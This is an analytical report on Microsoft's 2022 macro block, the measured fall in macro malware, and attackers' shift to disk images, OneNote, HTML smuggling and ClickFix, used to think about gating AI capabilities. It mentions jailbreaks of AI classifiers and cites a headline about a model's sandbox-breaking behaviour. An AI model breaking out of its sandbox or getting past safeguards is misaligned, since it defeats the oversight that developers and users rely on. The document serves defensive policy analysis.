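# Switching Dangerous Features Off by Default: Evidence from Macro Blocking and What It Says About Gating AI Capabilities

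## What does it mean to switch a dangerous feature off by default?

Word, Excel and the other Microsoft Office programs can run macros, which are small programs stored inside a document. Companies use them to automate spreadsheets and reports, but criminals also use them to install malicious software. For years, anyone who opened an emailed document containing a macro saw a bar headed "Security Warning" and could run the macro by clicking Enable Content. In 2022 Microsoft began replacing that bar, on Windows, with one headed "Security Risk", whose only button, Learn More, opens a help page. That page, *A potentially dangerous macro has been blocked*, advises that hardly anyone needs macros for everyday work. Office can still run the macro, but Microsoft's guide for administrators, *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, explains that the user must first save the file,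 open its properties and tick a box there.

A default-off feature exists in the product but does not work until someone takes a deliberate step to enable it. By that definition, macros were already default-off before 2022, since none ran until the user clicked. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) made this point a week after Microsoft announced the change. Microsoft changed the size of the step. A gate is any barrier a vendor places between a user and a risky capability, and gates differ greatly in how much work it takes to get through them.

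AI developers now gate some of what their models can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards covering cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that want Mythos have to apply and explain what they need it for. Macro blocking is similar enough to be a useful comparison, since researchers have spent several years tracking how criminals responded to it, while AI gates are much newer.

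### Kinds of gate, from weakest to strongest

| Gate | Who can open it | In software | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Anyone, with a click | The old Enable Content bar | A chatbot that adds a caution and answers anyway |
| Default block that a user can undo | The user, with some effort | The 2022 macro block | A coding agent that runs no commands until its user allows it |
| Block that only an administrator can undo | The employer's IT staff | An Office policy that turns macros off for all staff | A workplace chatbot whose web access only the IT department can switch on |
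| Verified access | People the vendor has checked | A hacking toolkit whose maker sells only to vetted security firms | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Complete withholding | Nobody outside the vendor | A feature the vendor has deleted | A model the developer keeps in-house |

The boundaries between rows are not sharp, and the same feature can belong in different rows for different people. Long before 2022, an administrator could set a policy that blocked macros in files from the internet, and Microsoft recommended doing so. The 2022 change applied roughly the same block to everyone whose administrator had never set the policy, or who had no administrator. OpenAI sorts its users in a comparable way. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists a default level of access for the general public, a looser one for verified security staff, and a still looser one for specialists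 who break into systems with the owner's permission.

Gates can also tighten or loosen over time, and those on macros and AI models have moved in opposite directions. Microsoft made it harder to use a feature that hundreds of millions of people already had. Anthropic began near the bottom row of the table. In April 2026 only about 40 organizations had access to its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By June it had released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. Opening a capability to successively larger groups is called staged access, and it makes the effect of the gate hard to measure. Macro abuse can be compared before and after Microsoft's change, but the public never had Mythos without safeguards, so nobody knows how much misuse there would have been.

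### Why a default matters when people can change it

Check Point Research gave two reasons to think a few extra clicks would make a real difference, both based on how the old attack worked. Criminals put a picture in the document telling the reader to press the button, and tens of thousands of readers did. First, someone who believes they are looking at an unpaid invoice or a court summons treats a warning as one more thing to click away. Second, it is easy to ask a stranger for a single click, but harder to talk them through a help page that says no legitimate company works this way, and then through four further steps.

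The other reason is that a default protects people who could not have set up the block themselves. A large company could already have imposed it by policy, or bought software that strips macros out of incoming mail. Check Point's example of someone who could not is a 17-year-old with a free antivirus program and no security department. She will never hear of the policy, so the only setting that helps her is the one the product ships with. Check Point also expected the change to hurt attackers who spend little on tools. It had studied one spammer who resented every penny he spent on them, and it imagined him giving up when he had to pay for a way around the block. Check Point sells protection against the same attacks, and it was making a forecast about two months before the block began to roll out, but its account of the mechanism is still good.

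The mechanism only partly carries over to AI. When a macro is blocked, the person who sees the warning bar is the intended victim, who doesn't want to run malicious code and will often stop if that is the easiest thing to do. The person stopped by an AI gate may be the attacker, who wants to get through and is willing to read the help page. A tick-box would barely slow attackers down, which is probably why Anthropic and OpenAI check who users are before loosening their cybersecurity safeguards.

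### The parts of an AI gate

Fable's gate relies mostly on classifiers, automated filters that read requests to a model, or its answers, and block those judged dangerous. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable's classifiers block penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weak points), the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and most biology research tasks. A different Anthropic model answers the blocked requests. Classifiers can miss dangerous content and block harmless content. When the first version of Fable came out in June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and caught some harmless requests.

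The opposite mistake is to let a dangerous request through. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. One jailbreak technique prompted the US government to impose export controls affecting Anthropic's models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

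Classifiers also struggle because much of cybersecurity is dual use, meaning that it serves both defenders and attackers, and better engineering can't fully remove this problem. OpenAI gives the example of a request for a working demonstration of a published flaw in a common web-development tool. At the default level, the model declines and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a system has the vulnerable version. For a verified defender, it writes the demonstration. A defender would use the demonstration to confirm that a repair works, while an attacker could use it to break in. Both might phrase the request identically, in which case the developer has to consider who is asking. Macros were dual use in a looser sense, since finance departments and criminals relied on the same Office feature, and Microsoft's block likewise depends on where a file came from and whom the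 user trusts.

### Less misuse of the feature, or less misuse?

People who ask whether a gate worked may mean how far misuse of the gated feature fell, or how far misuse as a whole fell. These can differ because attackers who lose one method can look for a substitute, which is another technique, tool or model that serves the same purpose. Displacement is misuse that moves to a substitute instead of stopping.

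Different measures of a gate's effect can give very different results, as some invented numbers show. Suppose criminals launch 100 attacks a month through a feature and 20 through the alternatives. After the vendor gates the feature, they launch 30 through it and 60 through the alternatives. Misuse of the feature has fallen by 70% and misuse of the alternatives has tripled, but a reader given only those two figures could not work out that total misuse fell by a quarter, from 120 attacks to 90. If the gate caused the alternatives to grow, 40 of the 70 attacks that left the feature moved elsewhere, so a little over half of the apparent gain was displacement. However, the alternatives might have been growing anyway.

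Attackers were already shifting to other methods while Microsoft was still rolling out the macro block. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre published an alert about the shift, *Changing Criminal Tactics in Response to Microsoft’s Blocking of Internet Macros*, in June 2022.

For AI, the obvious substitute is another model, either a competitor's product with weaker safeguards or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A developer can't check the identity of someone running a copy on their own computer or stop that person from removing its filters. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, found misuse of open-weight models harder to prevent and to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

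### What the data count

Nearly everything known about the macro block comes from threat intelligence, the information that security companies, governments and independent researchers gather about attackers. Much of it concerns initial access, the step in which an attacker first gets into a victim's computer or account. Attackers use malicious macros for this step. Theft, extortion and sabotage come later, if at all, so a count of break-in attempts is only an indirect measure of harm.

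The largest source is telemetry, the records that security products automatically send to their makers. Proofpoint, an email-security company that published much of the best-known data on macros, analyzes billions of messages a day, according to its *Crime Finds a Way*. But a product that detects an attack has often stopped it. Microsoft's older post *Macro-based malware infection is still increasing* notes that, despite its title, its figures are detections and not necessarily successful infections. Telemetry also covers only the vendor's customers. Proofpoint's include 85% of the Fortune 100, according to its *Human Factor 2025 Vol. 1* (2025). That data does not include Check Point's 17-year-old, although she is the sort of person a default helps most.

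Analysts then group part of the telemetry into campaigns. In email security, a campaign is a set of related malicious messages, of any size, that analysts attribute to one operation. Proofpoint's researchers do this by hand, and the company's *Phishing and URL-based threats* notes that campaigns are only a subset of its threat data. Campaign counts can be small enough for one group to dominate them. In the year to February 2025, Proofpoint scanned trillions of emails and documented about 80 campaigns in which state-backed hackers opened with a harmless conversation. One North Korean group ran almost 70% of them, so if that group alone had stopped for the year, the technique would have appeared to collapse. The macro data have the same weakness. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* attributes a jump in one type of Excel macro in March 2022 to what was probably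 a single prolific gang, the one behind the Emotet malware.

The number of campaigns also doesn't show how many victims there were. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used public catalogue of attacks, defines a campaign as any group of intrusions in a given period with common targets and objectives. It lists a five-day ransomware attack as one campaign. It also lists as one campaign the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, in which Russian intelligence tampered with a software update and affected about 18,000 customers, though the hackers went on to break into far fewer. Google Threat Intelligence has separate categories for operations with one attacker and one victim and for those with one attacker and many victims. If the number of campaigns halves, the number of victims may also halve, stay the same or rise.

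Other kinds of evidence are scarcer and in some ways better. Companies that discover a break-in often hire specialists to investigate, and the specialists' incident-response cases record how the attacker got in. These cases exclude victims who never noticed the break-in or couldn't afford the help. Researchers and police also read the forums where criminals trade tools and complain about them. Forum posts are a good guide to what is for sale and what has stopped working, though they include a fair amount of boasting. Occasionally someone leaks or seizes a gang's private messages, as happened to the ransomware group Conti in 2022. Such chat logs cover only one group for a limited time, but they can include the attackers' own reasons for changing their methods, which counts of attachments can't show.

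## How did Microsoft block macros, and how far did macro abuse fall?

Microsoft has twice made macros hard to run, first around 2000 and again in 2022. The first time, it set Office to ignore most macros, but in 2007 it gave users an easy way to turn them back on. Macro malware declined under the strict default and returned some years after Microsoft relaxed it. That history is a rough check on the claim that the 2022 block worked.

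### Macro defaults before 2022

Concept, the first macro virus to spread widely, appeared in 1995 and infected Word files. By late 1997 it reportedly accounted for half of all virus infections, according to Check Point Research. Macro viruses of that period copied themselves. As Ducklin explained in *That didn’t last!* (2022), an infected document could put its macros into a central template, from which they could spread to every document the user opened or created. Microsoft's *Protecting Office Documents from Macro Viruses* describes Office 97's defence, a dialog box that appeared before a document opened and let the user enable or disable its macros.

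Office 2000 added a stricter setting called High, under which Office ran a macro only if it carried a digital signature (a cryptographic mark showing who wrote it) from someone the user trusted. Office ignored all other macros without telling the user. Accounts differ on when High became the default. Bontchev (2006) wrote in *The real reason for the decline of the macro virus* that Microsoft left it off in Office 2000 and turned it on in later versions, while Softpanorama, a technical reference site, gives High as the default for Word 2000. Jeanne Sheldon of the Office team said in an interview published by Microsoft (2002) that Office XP, released in May 2001, used High in every application. Word therefore seems to have switched first, and the other programs followed with XP.

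| Office version | Default treatment of an unsigned macro | Macro malware in those years |
|---|---|---|
| Office 97 | A dialog box asks the user before the document opens | The dominant kind of virus |
| Word 2000, then all of Office XP and 2003 | Office ignores the macro silently | A peak in April 2000, then a long decline |
| Office 2007 | The document opens with the macro off, and a bar lets the user enable it | Almost extinct |
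| Office 2010 and later | The same, with a single Enable Content button | A return in 2014, then heavy use |
| Office on Windows after the 2022 change | For files from the internet, no button; the user has to change the file's properties | A steep fall |

Macro malware receded under the strict default. *VBA is not dead!* (Szappanos, 2014) tracked this using monthly prevalence figures from the trade magazine Virus Bulletin. Macro viruses dominated the second half of the 1990s, declined slowly after 2001, and by 2014 had been practically extinct for about five years.

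Bontchev, a virus researcher who had argued for a setting of this kind, thought it worked because it was silent. If Office had shown a warning, he wrote, most users would have clicked OK without thinking. People often exchange documents but very rarely macros, so hardly anyone noticed that something was missing. He rejected the idea that users had become more careful, because they were still opening programs emailed by strangers.

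Check Point instead attributes the decline to crime turning into a business after 2000, when criminals found that macros couldn't record keystrokes or intercept web traffic. Bontchev had already answered a version of this argument in 2006, pointing out that a macro can install an ordinary program that does whatever the macro can't. The slowness of the decline also fits Bontchev's account, because customers kept old versions of Office for years. Lagadec (2019), in *Advanced VBA Macros Attack And Defence*, estimated that a change to Office used to take two or three years to reach everyone. The timing of the peak fits less well, because Bontchev dates it to April 2000, a year before Office XP went on sale. The strict default can therefore explain the start of the decline only if Word 2000 already had it.

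Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* explains why the company then relaxed the old default, which had given users no option to enable an unsigned macro. Microsoft wanted people to be able to read a document without first answering a question about macros that they might not understand. Office 2007 therefore opened the document with its macros off and showed a bar that let the user enable them. In the same guide, Microsoft acknowledged that most users dismissed security warnings to get on with their work.

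The new design was weaker than the Office 97 dialog box in one respect, because it showed users the attacker's document before they decided whether to enable its macros. Lagadec's timeline links the return of macro malware to this order of events and to the single Enable Content button in Office 2010.

Attackers returned to macros in 2014, using them as downloaders, small programs that fetch the real malware from the attacker's server. Virus Bulletin's *Macro malware on the rise again* (2014) described very small attacks early that year, usually on targets that already had macros enabled, and then a sudden change. The Register (2015) reported that by the following spring Microsoft had counted about 501,000 affected machines within a few months, roughly a quarter of them in the United States and another quarter in Britain. According to Lagadec, the Emotet gang alone was sending hundreds of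 thousands of emails with macros every day at the end of 2019.

Macro malware did not return until seven years after Office 2007, so an easy click was not enough by itself to bring it back. Slow upgrades account for part of the delay. Check Point adds that criminals had more or less forgotten about macros and had to rediscover them. Macro viruses had been declining for years before Office 2007 introduced the notification bar, although Microsoft's malware researchers credited the bar with that decline in a statement that SecurityWeek quoted. This history is fairly good evidence that a strict default suppresses macro malware, but weaker evidence about how quickly attackers notice when a default loosens.

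### How Office decides whether to run a macro

The 2022 block depends on the Mark of the Web, a label Windows attaches to a file that came from the internet. The label includes a number for the zone the file came from. Office blocks macros by default in files from zone 3, the internet, but not in those from zone 2, which is for sites that the user or an administrator has marked as trusted. When someone opens a labelled file that contains macros, Office goes through a series of checks and stops at the first one that settles the matter. For subscription versions, Microsoft gives this order:

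1. Office looks at where the file is. If it is in a Trusted Location, a folder that someone has designated as safe, the macros run.
2. Office looks for a digital signature. If the computer already lists the signer as a trusted publisher, the macros run.
3. Office looks for a policy from the organization's administrator. If there is one, it decides whether the macros run.
4. Office checks whether the user clicked Enable Content on this same file before the change. If so, the macros run.
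5. If nothing has settled the matter, Office blocks the macros and shows the Security Risk bar.

Microsoft changed only the last step, where Office previously showed the bar with the Enable Content button unless the user had altered the settings.

Office checks a macro's location and signature before it checks policy, so a macro in a trusted folder runs even where the administrator has blocked macros from the internet. Microsoft therefore advises administrators to use such folders sparingly and to control who can save files to them. Trusting a publisher allows every macro validly signed with the same certificate, and that trust applies to all of Windows as well as to Office.

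Administrators can loosen the block by marking a file server or website as trusted, installing a publisher's certificate on employees' computers, or setting a policy that restores the old Enable Content bar. Microsoft recommends restoring the bar only temporarily, while a company tests how the block affects its work. The policies work only in the enterprise edition of Microsoft 365 Apps, so a small company with the business edition couldn't have used them to impose the block on its staff before 2022.

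The block applies only to Office on Windows, not on Macs, phones or the web. Microsoft began with Access, Excel, PowerPoint, Visio and Word, added Publisher in February 2023, and did not add Project until August 2024. The default is also milder in some ways than the one Microsoft abandoned in 2007. Office XP silently ignored unsigned macros from any source. The 2022 default does not affect most internal files, and when it blocks a macro, it tells the user and links to instructions for unblocking it.

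### The rollout and the July pause

Microsoft started with Excel 4.0 (XL4) macros, an older and less common kind that dates from 1992 and consists of commands in spreadsheet cells. ThreatDown's *Microsoft is now disabling Excel 4.0 macros by default* reported that Microsoft told customers in October 2021 that it would turn them off by default. Office customers receive updates on different schedules, which Microsoft calls channels. Microsoft began rolling out the new default to the Current Channel in October and to a slower channel for businesses in December, and scheduled it for the slowest channel in July 2022.

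Most macros use a different language, Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). Microsoft announced on February 7, 2022 that it would block VBA macros in files from the internet, and on April 12 it began rolling out the block to customers who get early previews of Office.

Microsoft then began rolling back the change. On July 6 a Microsoft employee, Angela Robertson, wrote in a comment that the rollback was a response to feedback, and apologized that it had begun before it was announced (The Hacker News, 2022). Microsoft later said that the rollback was temporary and that it remained committed to the change. *Office macro security* (Ducklin, 2022) traced the complaints largely to organizations that shared documents through cloud services, including Microsoft's own SharePoint and OneDrive. Their staff treated these outside servers as part of the company network, but Windows had not been configured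 to do the same, so Office blocked macros in files from them.

On July 20 Microsoft announced that it was resuming the rollout, and a week later it began releasing the block to the Current Channel. It seems to have changed the instructions but not the block itself. Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes* counted about a thousand new words in the guide for administrators, mostly in a table on how to unblock documents. Two business channels got the block in October 2022, and the slowest channel got it on January 10, 2023, eleven months after Microsoft first announced the block.

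### How much macro abuse fell

The best-known figure was published on July 28, 2022, one day after the rollout restarted. Proofpoint found about 66% fewer campaigns with macro-enabled attachments (VBA and XL4 combined) in June 2022 than in October 2021. VBA campaigns alone fell by about 70% over the same period, from just under 70 to just over 21, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022).

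The fall in VBA campaigns is similar when measured from the 2021 monthly average instead of from October. Proofpoint saw almost 700 VBA campaigns in 2021, and nearly as many with XL4, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. That averages just under 60 VBA campaigns a month, so October was somewhat above normal, but the fall from the average to June 2022 is still about 64%.

Proofpoint's definition of a macro campaign may matter more. Its figure covers macro documents attached to emails, but some attackers had started putting such documents inside other kinds of file. If Proofpoint classed those campaigns by the outer file, it would have overstated the fall in macro use. Its later data make this less of a worry. A second study, covering January 2021 to March 2023, again found a drop of nearly 66% and added that macros had "barely made an appearance" so far in 2023, according to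 CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023). Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* (2023) gives this drop as the change over the course of 2022, so it is a separate measurement from the July 2022 one, although the numbers are the same.

IBM X-Force (2024), IBM's threat-intelligence team, counted emails instead of campaigns. It saw 93% less spam carrying malicious VBA documents in 2023 than in 2022, and almost none after late March 2023. IBM's 93% and Proofpoint's 66% don't measure the same thing, because counting emails gives more weight to gangs that send in bulk. IBM's period also starts after much of Proofpoint's decline had happened. Still, two companies with different customers and methods both saw macros almost disappear from criminal email by the spring of 2023. Microsoft, which could have added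 its own figures, declined to comment on the decline for The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022).

### Whether the block caused the fall

The main difficulty in crediting the VBA block with the decline is that macro campaigns had fallen by two-thirds before most Office users had it. By the end of June 2022, Microsoft had released the block to preview customers and presumably to some ordinary users, since it later spoke of "resuming" the rollout in the Current Channel. Businesses on the slower channels did not have it yet. The XL4 change, however, could have reduced XL4 campaigns directly, because many customers had it by the end of 2021.

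Proofpoint says attackers were responding to the announcements. Sherrod DeGrippo, then its vice-president of threat research, told Computer Weekly that they started working on ways around the block as soon as Microsoft announced it, which put them ahead of the rollout. Emotet's operators tried out a different type of Excel file in the spring of 2022, and she told IT Pro (*Microsoft's secure VBA macro rules already being bypassed by hackers*) that this was "absolutely" linked to the new rules.

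This is believable for gangs that plan ahead, but it doesn't fit every month of the data. Proofpoint's count starts in October 2021, four months before Microsoft announced the VBA block. Some attackers may have taken the XL4 change as a sign of what was coming, and others may have been moving away from macros for unrelated reasons. HP's security division detected 588% more attacks through Excel add-ins in the last quarter of 2021 than in the quarter before, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Cyberattacks via Excel add-ins jump nearly 600 percent*. VBA campaigns rose slightly in March and April 2022, just after the announcement, then fell again in May and June. Proofpoint found that several groups were responsible for the rise. Perhaps some attackers were using macros while they still could, but the counts can't confirm that.

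Emotet's activity distorts the figures, mostly by making the decline in macro abuse look smaller than it was. Police took the gang's network offline in January 2021, so it was largely absent from the baseline year. It then returned and sent more than 25 million messages in 2022, over twice as many as any other group, according to Proofpoint (2023), which also found it slow to adapt to the end of macros. Proofpoint's *The Human Factor 2023* (2023) attributes the large spikes in macro messages that year to Emotet. Its return therefore raised the 2022 figures and hid some of the decline among other groups. IBM's figure for 2023 is more likely to overstate the decline. Emotet was one of the last groups that X-Force saw using macros, and when a gang that large stops sending them, the number of macro emails falls steeply whatever other groups do.

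Trouble among the criminal gangs does not seem to explain the fall in macro use. The ransomware group Conti suffered its leak in 2022, and Qakbot, malware spread by several large email gangs, was disrupted in August 2023. The Qakbot disruption came too late to be a cause, since macros had almost vanished from IBM's data five months earlier. If macro campaigns had fallen because gangs were closing down, their other campaigns should have fallen too, but Proofpoint found that campaigns using certain other attachments rose by nearly 175% between October 2021 and June 2022. Some gangs also dropped macros and kept operating. TA570, Proofpoint's label for one of the gangs behind Qakbot, had used macros almost exclusively before the block and later tried as many as six different methods in a month.

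The July pause, when Microsoft removed the block and then restored it, can't show what would have happened if Microsoft had dropped the plan. DeGrippo said the pause had no notable effect on attackers, but it lasted only about three weeks and Microsoft had promised that the block would return, so a gang that had already built something new had little reason to go back to macros.

The best evidence that the block caused the fall is that macros stayed rare. If one gang's holiday or one police operation had caused the lull, it would have ended when somebody else took up the technique, which was easy and familiar. Instead, macro use was close to zero in early 2023, when the block had reached every Office update channel, and in IBM's data it stayed there for the rest of the year. Every attacker heard the same announcement, so there is no comparison group and the exact share of the fall that Microsoft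 caused is unknown, but a reasonable estimate is that it caused most of it. Macro malware had also dwindled the last time Office stopped offering users an easy way to run it, which supports this estimate.

### The effect of announcing the block in advance

Attackers had 24 weeks between the announcement and the release to the Current Channel, and longer if their targets were on a slower update schedule. They seem to have used the time to prepare replacements. A surprise block would have disrupted them more, at least for a few weeks, but it would also have broken legitimate spreadsheets without warning. Even with five months' notice, so many customers were unprepared in July that Microsoft had to stop the rollout.

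Advance notice also affects how to measure a gate's effect. Much of the decline in macro abuse happened before July 27, 2022, so a researcher who compared the periods just before and just after that date would have found a fairly small change and might have concluded that the block did little. Comparing with the months before the announcement avoids that mistake but leaves more time for unrelated events to affect the numbers.

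### Macro abuse in 2025 and 2026

Proofpoint's counts run to early 2023 and IBM's to the end of that year, so neither shows how much macro abuse remained in 2025 and 2026. Both also mainly reflect large email campaigns. A spy who sends one document to one embassy hardly affects the totals, and the small attacks of early 2014 show that macros can stay in occasional use against chosen targets while the overall numbers look negligible.

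By design, macros still run in files that users trusted before the change, in trusted folders, and in companies whose administrators have restored the old warning bar. Attackers can also try to talk victims through the unblocking steps. Microsoft anticipates this on its help page by asking blocked users whether they were expecting the file and whether a stranger is encouraging them to enable its content.

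## Where did attackers go after macros?

Most of the gangs that gave up macros kept sending malware by email but changed the attachments. The macro block closed one way of running code on a victim's computer, but Windows and Office had many others. By 2026 criminals had used about seven replacements. One lasted three months, and others are still in heavy use.

### Disk images, archives and shortcuts

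The first big replacement was the disk image, a single file that holds the contents of a whole disk. Disk images were useful to attackers in 2022 because of a flaw in Windows, which put the Mark of the Web on an image from the internet but not on the files inside it. Office therefore treated a document from the image as a local file and still offered the Enable Content button. Many attackers didn't use a document at all. CrowdStrike's *QakBot eCrime Campaign Leverages Microsoft OneNote Attachments* describes disk images in which the infection started from a shortcut, the kind of small file that normally opens a program from the desktop.

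Archives such as ZIP and RAR files offered attackers a similar but less dependable way around macro blocking. In *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images as macro usage dwindles?*, an analysis for the security firm Sophos, Wixey explained that most popular archive programs copied the label to the files they unpacked.

As macros declined, Proofpoint saw the use of other attachments (disk images, archives and shortcuts) rise by nearly 175%. The use of ISO files, one kind of disk image, rose by over 150% between October 2021 and June 2022. Proofpoint saw 15 groups using ISO files in that period, and more than half of them began doing so after January 2022, which is consistent with a reaction to Microsoft's announcement that February.

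The 1,675% rise in campaigns with shortcuts was so large mostly because they had been rare. It means multiplying by 17.75, and the smallest whole numbers that fit exactly are 4 campaigns in October and 71 in June. If those were the real counts, the monthly count rose by 67. The same increase from a starting count of 40 would have been a rise of 168%. VBA campaigns fell by 70%, a loss of nearly 50 a month, so the two changes were much closer in number of campaigns than in percentage terms.

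HP's figure for Excel add-ins in late 2021 may also have been measured from a small base. Proofpoint had expected attackers to favour add-ins over macros, but in mid-2022 it was still seeing far fewer add-ins than disk images, shortcuts or even macros.

Sophos's detections only partly fit this account. Wixey found that Office documents declined between April and September 2022, while disk images rose to a peak in July. Ordinary archives changed little, apart from a spike in early September. He wrote that it was "hard to say" whether archives were making up for the lost macros.

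Microsoft fixed the labelling flaw in November 2022, and CrowdStrike saw the use of ISO files start to decline soon after. In 2023, ISO files made up only 3% of the archives and disk images that IBM X-Force saw in malicious email, and IMG files, another kind of disk image, made up 1.39%. IBM attributes these low shares to email filters. People rarely have a good reason to email a disk image, so a filter can treat every one as suspicious.

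Both explanations are probably right, since the fix removed the main advantage of a disk image and the filters made it harder to deliver one. Sophos's detections had peaked four months before the fix, so the fix may have hastened a decline that had already begun. The use of shortcuts peaked in June and September 2022, according to CyberScoop, though at least one large group kept using them until 2025.

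The new methods involved more steps than a macro. In several attacks that Sophos investigated in August 2022, the email led to a download link, a disk image, a shortcut and a script before the malware ran. Wixey thought this helped defenders, because every extra step is another chance to stop the attack. IBM X-Force saw attack chains grow even longer in 2023, but argued that each piece of a long chain is harder to detect and that attackers use the extra steps to screen out researchers. Settling this would require figures on how often the longer chains succeed compared with macros.

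### HTML smuggling and OneNote

HTML smuggling overlapped with disk images. The attacker emails a web page with malware encoded inside it, and the victim's browser reassembles the malware when the page opens. The technique is only partly a substitute for macros, because Microsoft's *HTML smuggling surges* (2021) reported its growth three months before the company announced the VBA block.

The use of HTML smuggling rose sharply between June and October 2022, fell back, and rose again in February 2023. One of the heaviest users was TA577, a prolific Russian-speaking group that Computer Weekly links to two families of ransomware. Most of the HTML smuggling that IBM X-Force saw in 2023 came in March, and the year's total was 96% lower than in 2022. IBM attributes the fall to better endpoint detection, software that watches for suspicious behaviour on the computer itself. A web page that produces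 a "download" without any network traffic is suspicious, and a page with malware packed into it is unusually large.

Attackers next turned to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. OneNote files can contain other files, so attackers inserted a malicious file, covered it with a picture of an Open button, and asked the reader to double-click. OneNote showed a warning, but the user could dismiss it by clicking OK. Gangs that had relied on macros could therefore keep using almost the same trick.

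Proofpoint found more than 50 OneNote campaigns in January 2023, according to TechRadar's *Malicious use of Microsoft OneNote documents on the rise*, and many antivirus programs missed some of the samples. IBM X-Force saw large campaigns from several major gangs, including TA570, TA577 and Emotet, but very little after March.

Microsoft responded with another default block, which, like the macro block, replaced one click with more steps. Microsoft's *OneNote blocks embedded files that have dangerous extensions* explains that users can no longer open these files inside OneNote and have to save them to the computer first.

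IBM credits this block with ending the OneNote campaigns, but the dates don't fit well. Microsoft began releasing it on May 1, 2023, a month after the campaigns had stopped. Businesses on the slowest update channel didn't get it until January 2024, and volume-licensed versions of Office never did. The gangs may have stopped because they heard a block was coming, as they had with macros. Email filtering is at least as plausible an explanation, because CrowdStrike was telling companies to consider blocking OneNote files at the mail server before Microsoft acted.

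### Links, PDFs and old Office flaws

A link can lead to the same malware without the sender attaching anything dangerous. Attackers put links in the email itself or in an attached PDF. CyberScoop reported that several initial access brokers (groups that break into companies and sell the access to other criminals) started using PDFs in December 2022 and sent many more in early 2023. According to IBM X-Force, most TA577 campaigns after the spring of 2023 used links or PDFs containing links.

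Attackers still used some older methods, but later in the attack chain. According to Computer Weekly, TA570 sent PDFs that directed the reader to a password-protected archive containing a disk image, which held a shortcut. A filter that rejects disk images attached to emails wouldn't have caught this attack, because the email contained only a PDF.

ITPro's *Malicious URLs overtake email attachments as the biggest malware threat* reported that Proofpoint found attackers using links four times as often as attachments in malicious email. But Proofpoint saw roughly 3.7 billion threats with links over six months, and only 8.3 million of them, about one in 450, were meant to deliver malware. Criminals used macros mainly to install malware, so very few of the threats with links can count as a replacement for macros.

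Attachments have changed in the same way. In the second quarter of 2026, malware made up 4–6% of the malicious attachments in Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026), and the rest tried to steal passwords. Web pages were the most common type of malicious attachment that quarter, and many were fake sign-in screens or led to one. A file format can therefore stay popular with attackers after they mostly stop using it to deliver malware.

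Other attackers stayed with Office documents and exploited old flaws in the software. The flaw exploited most often in the malicious email that IBM X-Force saw in 2023 was in Equation Editor, a tool for typing formulas. Microsoft had released a fix for it in November 2017. Documents exploiting it arrived in large waves in March, May and July, carrying cheap and widely sold malware. IBM presents this as a reaction to the loss of macros. That can't be the whole explanation for some victims, because a copy of Office that hasn't been updated since 2017 never received the macro block, so macros would still have worked on it.

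### ClickFix: getting users to run the command themselves

The most important replacement now is a technique researchers call ClickFix, which needs no malicious attachment. A web page shows a fake error message, or a fake test of whether the visitor is human, and tells the visitor to fix the problem by copying a command and running it on their own computer. Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix* explains that the technique gets past email filters and other defences against malicious downloads because users run the command themselves. Blocking macros doesn't stop it, because the victim never opens an Office document.

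Proofpoint first saw ClickFix in 2024. Microsoft (2025) dated the surge in ClickFix use to November 2024 and found both criminals and state-backed hackers using it. In the year the report covers, ClickFix accounted for 47% of the attacks that Microsoft's Defender Experts, analysts who monitor customers' systems, notified customers about. Phishing accounted for 35%. These are shares of the attacks in those notifications, not of all break-ins. Among the cases Microsoft's incident responders handled, attackers got in through social engineering, the category where ClickFix would most naturally belong, in 10%.

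More recent figures show that ClickFix was still widespread in 2026:

- ESET (2026), a Slovak antivirus company, detected more than twice as much of it in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025.
- The security company ReliaQuest found that it had become criminals' leading way of delivering malware, Palmer (2026) reported in *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique*. ReliaQuest saw it used against Mac users as well as Windows users.
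- Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) found that 19% of ransomware cases in the third quarter began with malware, mostly delivered through ClickFix.

Netskope Threat Labs ranked ClickFix first worldwide in its threat statistics, although ClickFix activity was 31% lower than in the previous period.

ClickFix complicates the explanation of why the macro block worked. Check Point had argued that attackers would struggle to talk people through several steps, yet ClickFix victims follow several steps. The difference may be that people trying to unblock a macro see Microsoft's warning and a help page that advises against it, whereas ClickFix victims read only the attacker's instructions. If so, the warning may have contributed more to the block's success than the extra clicks did.

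It is also unclear how far attackers turned to ClickFix because macros were blocked. ClickFix took off more than two years after Microsoft announced the VBA block, and attackers tried and dropped several other methods in between. They might have discovered it even if macros had stayed easy to run. The block probably made them more eager to look for something like it, but nobody can say how much of today's ClickFix activity would otherwise have used macros.

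Proofpoint's researchers surveyed the replacements in 2023 and thought it unlikely that any one method would last as long as macros had, according to Computer Weekly. ClickFix has come closest, with about two years of heavy use so far.

### Leaders and followers

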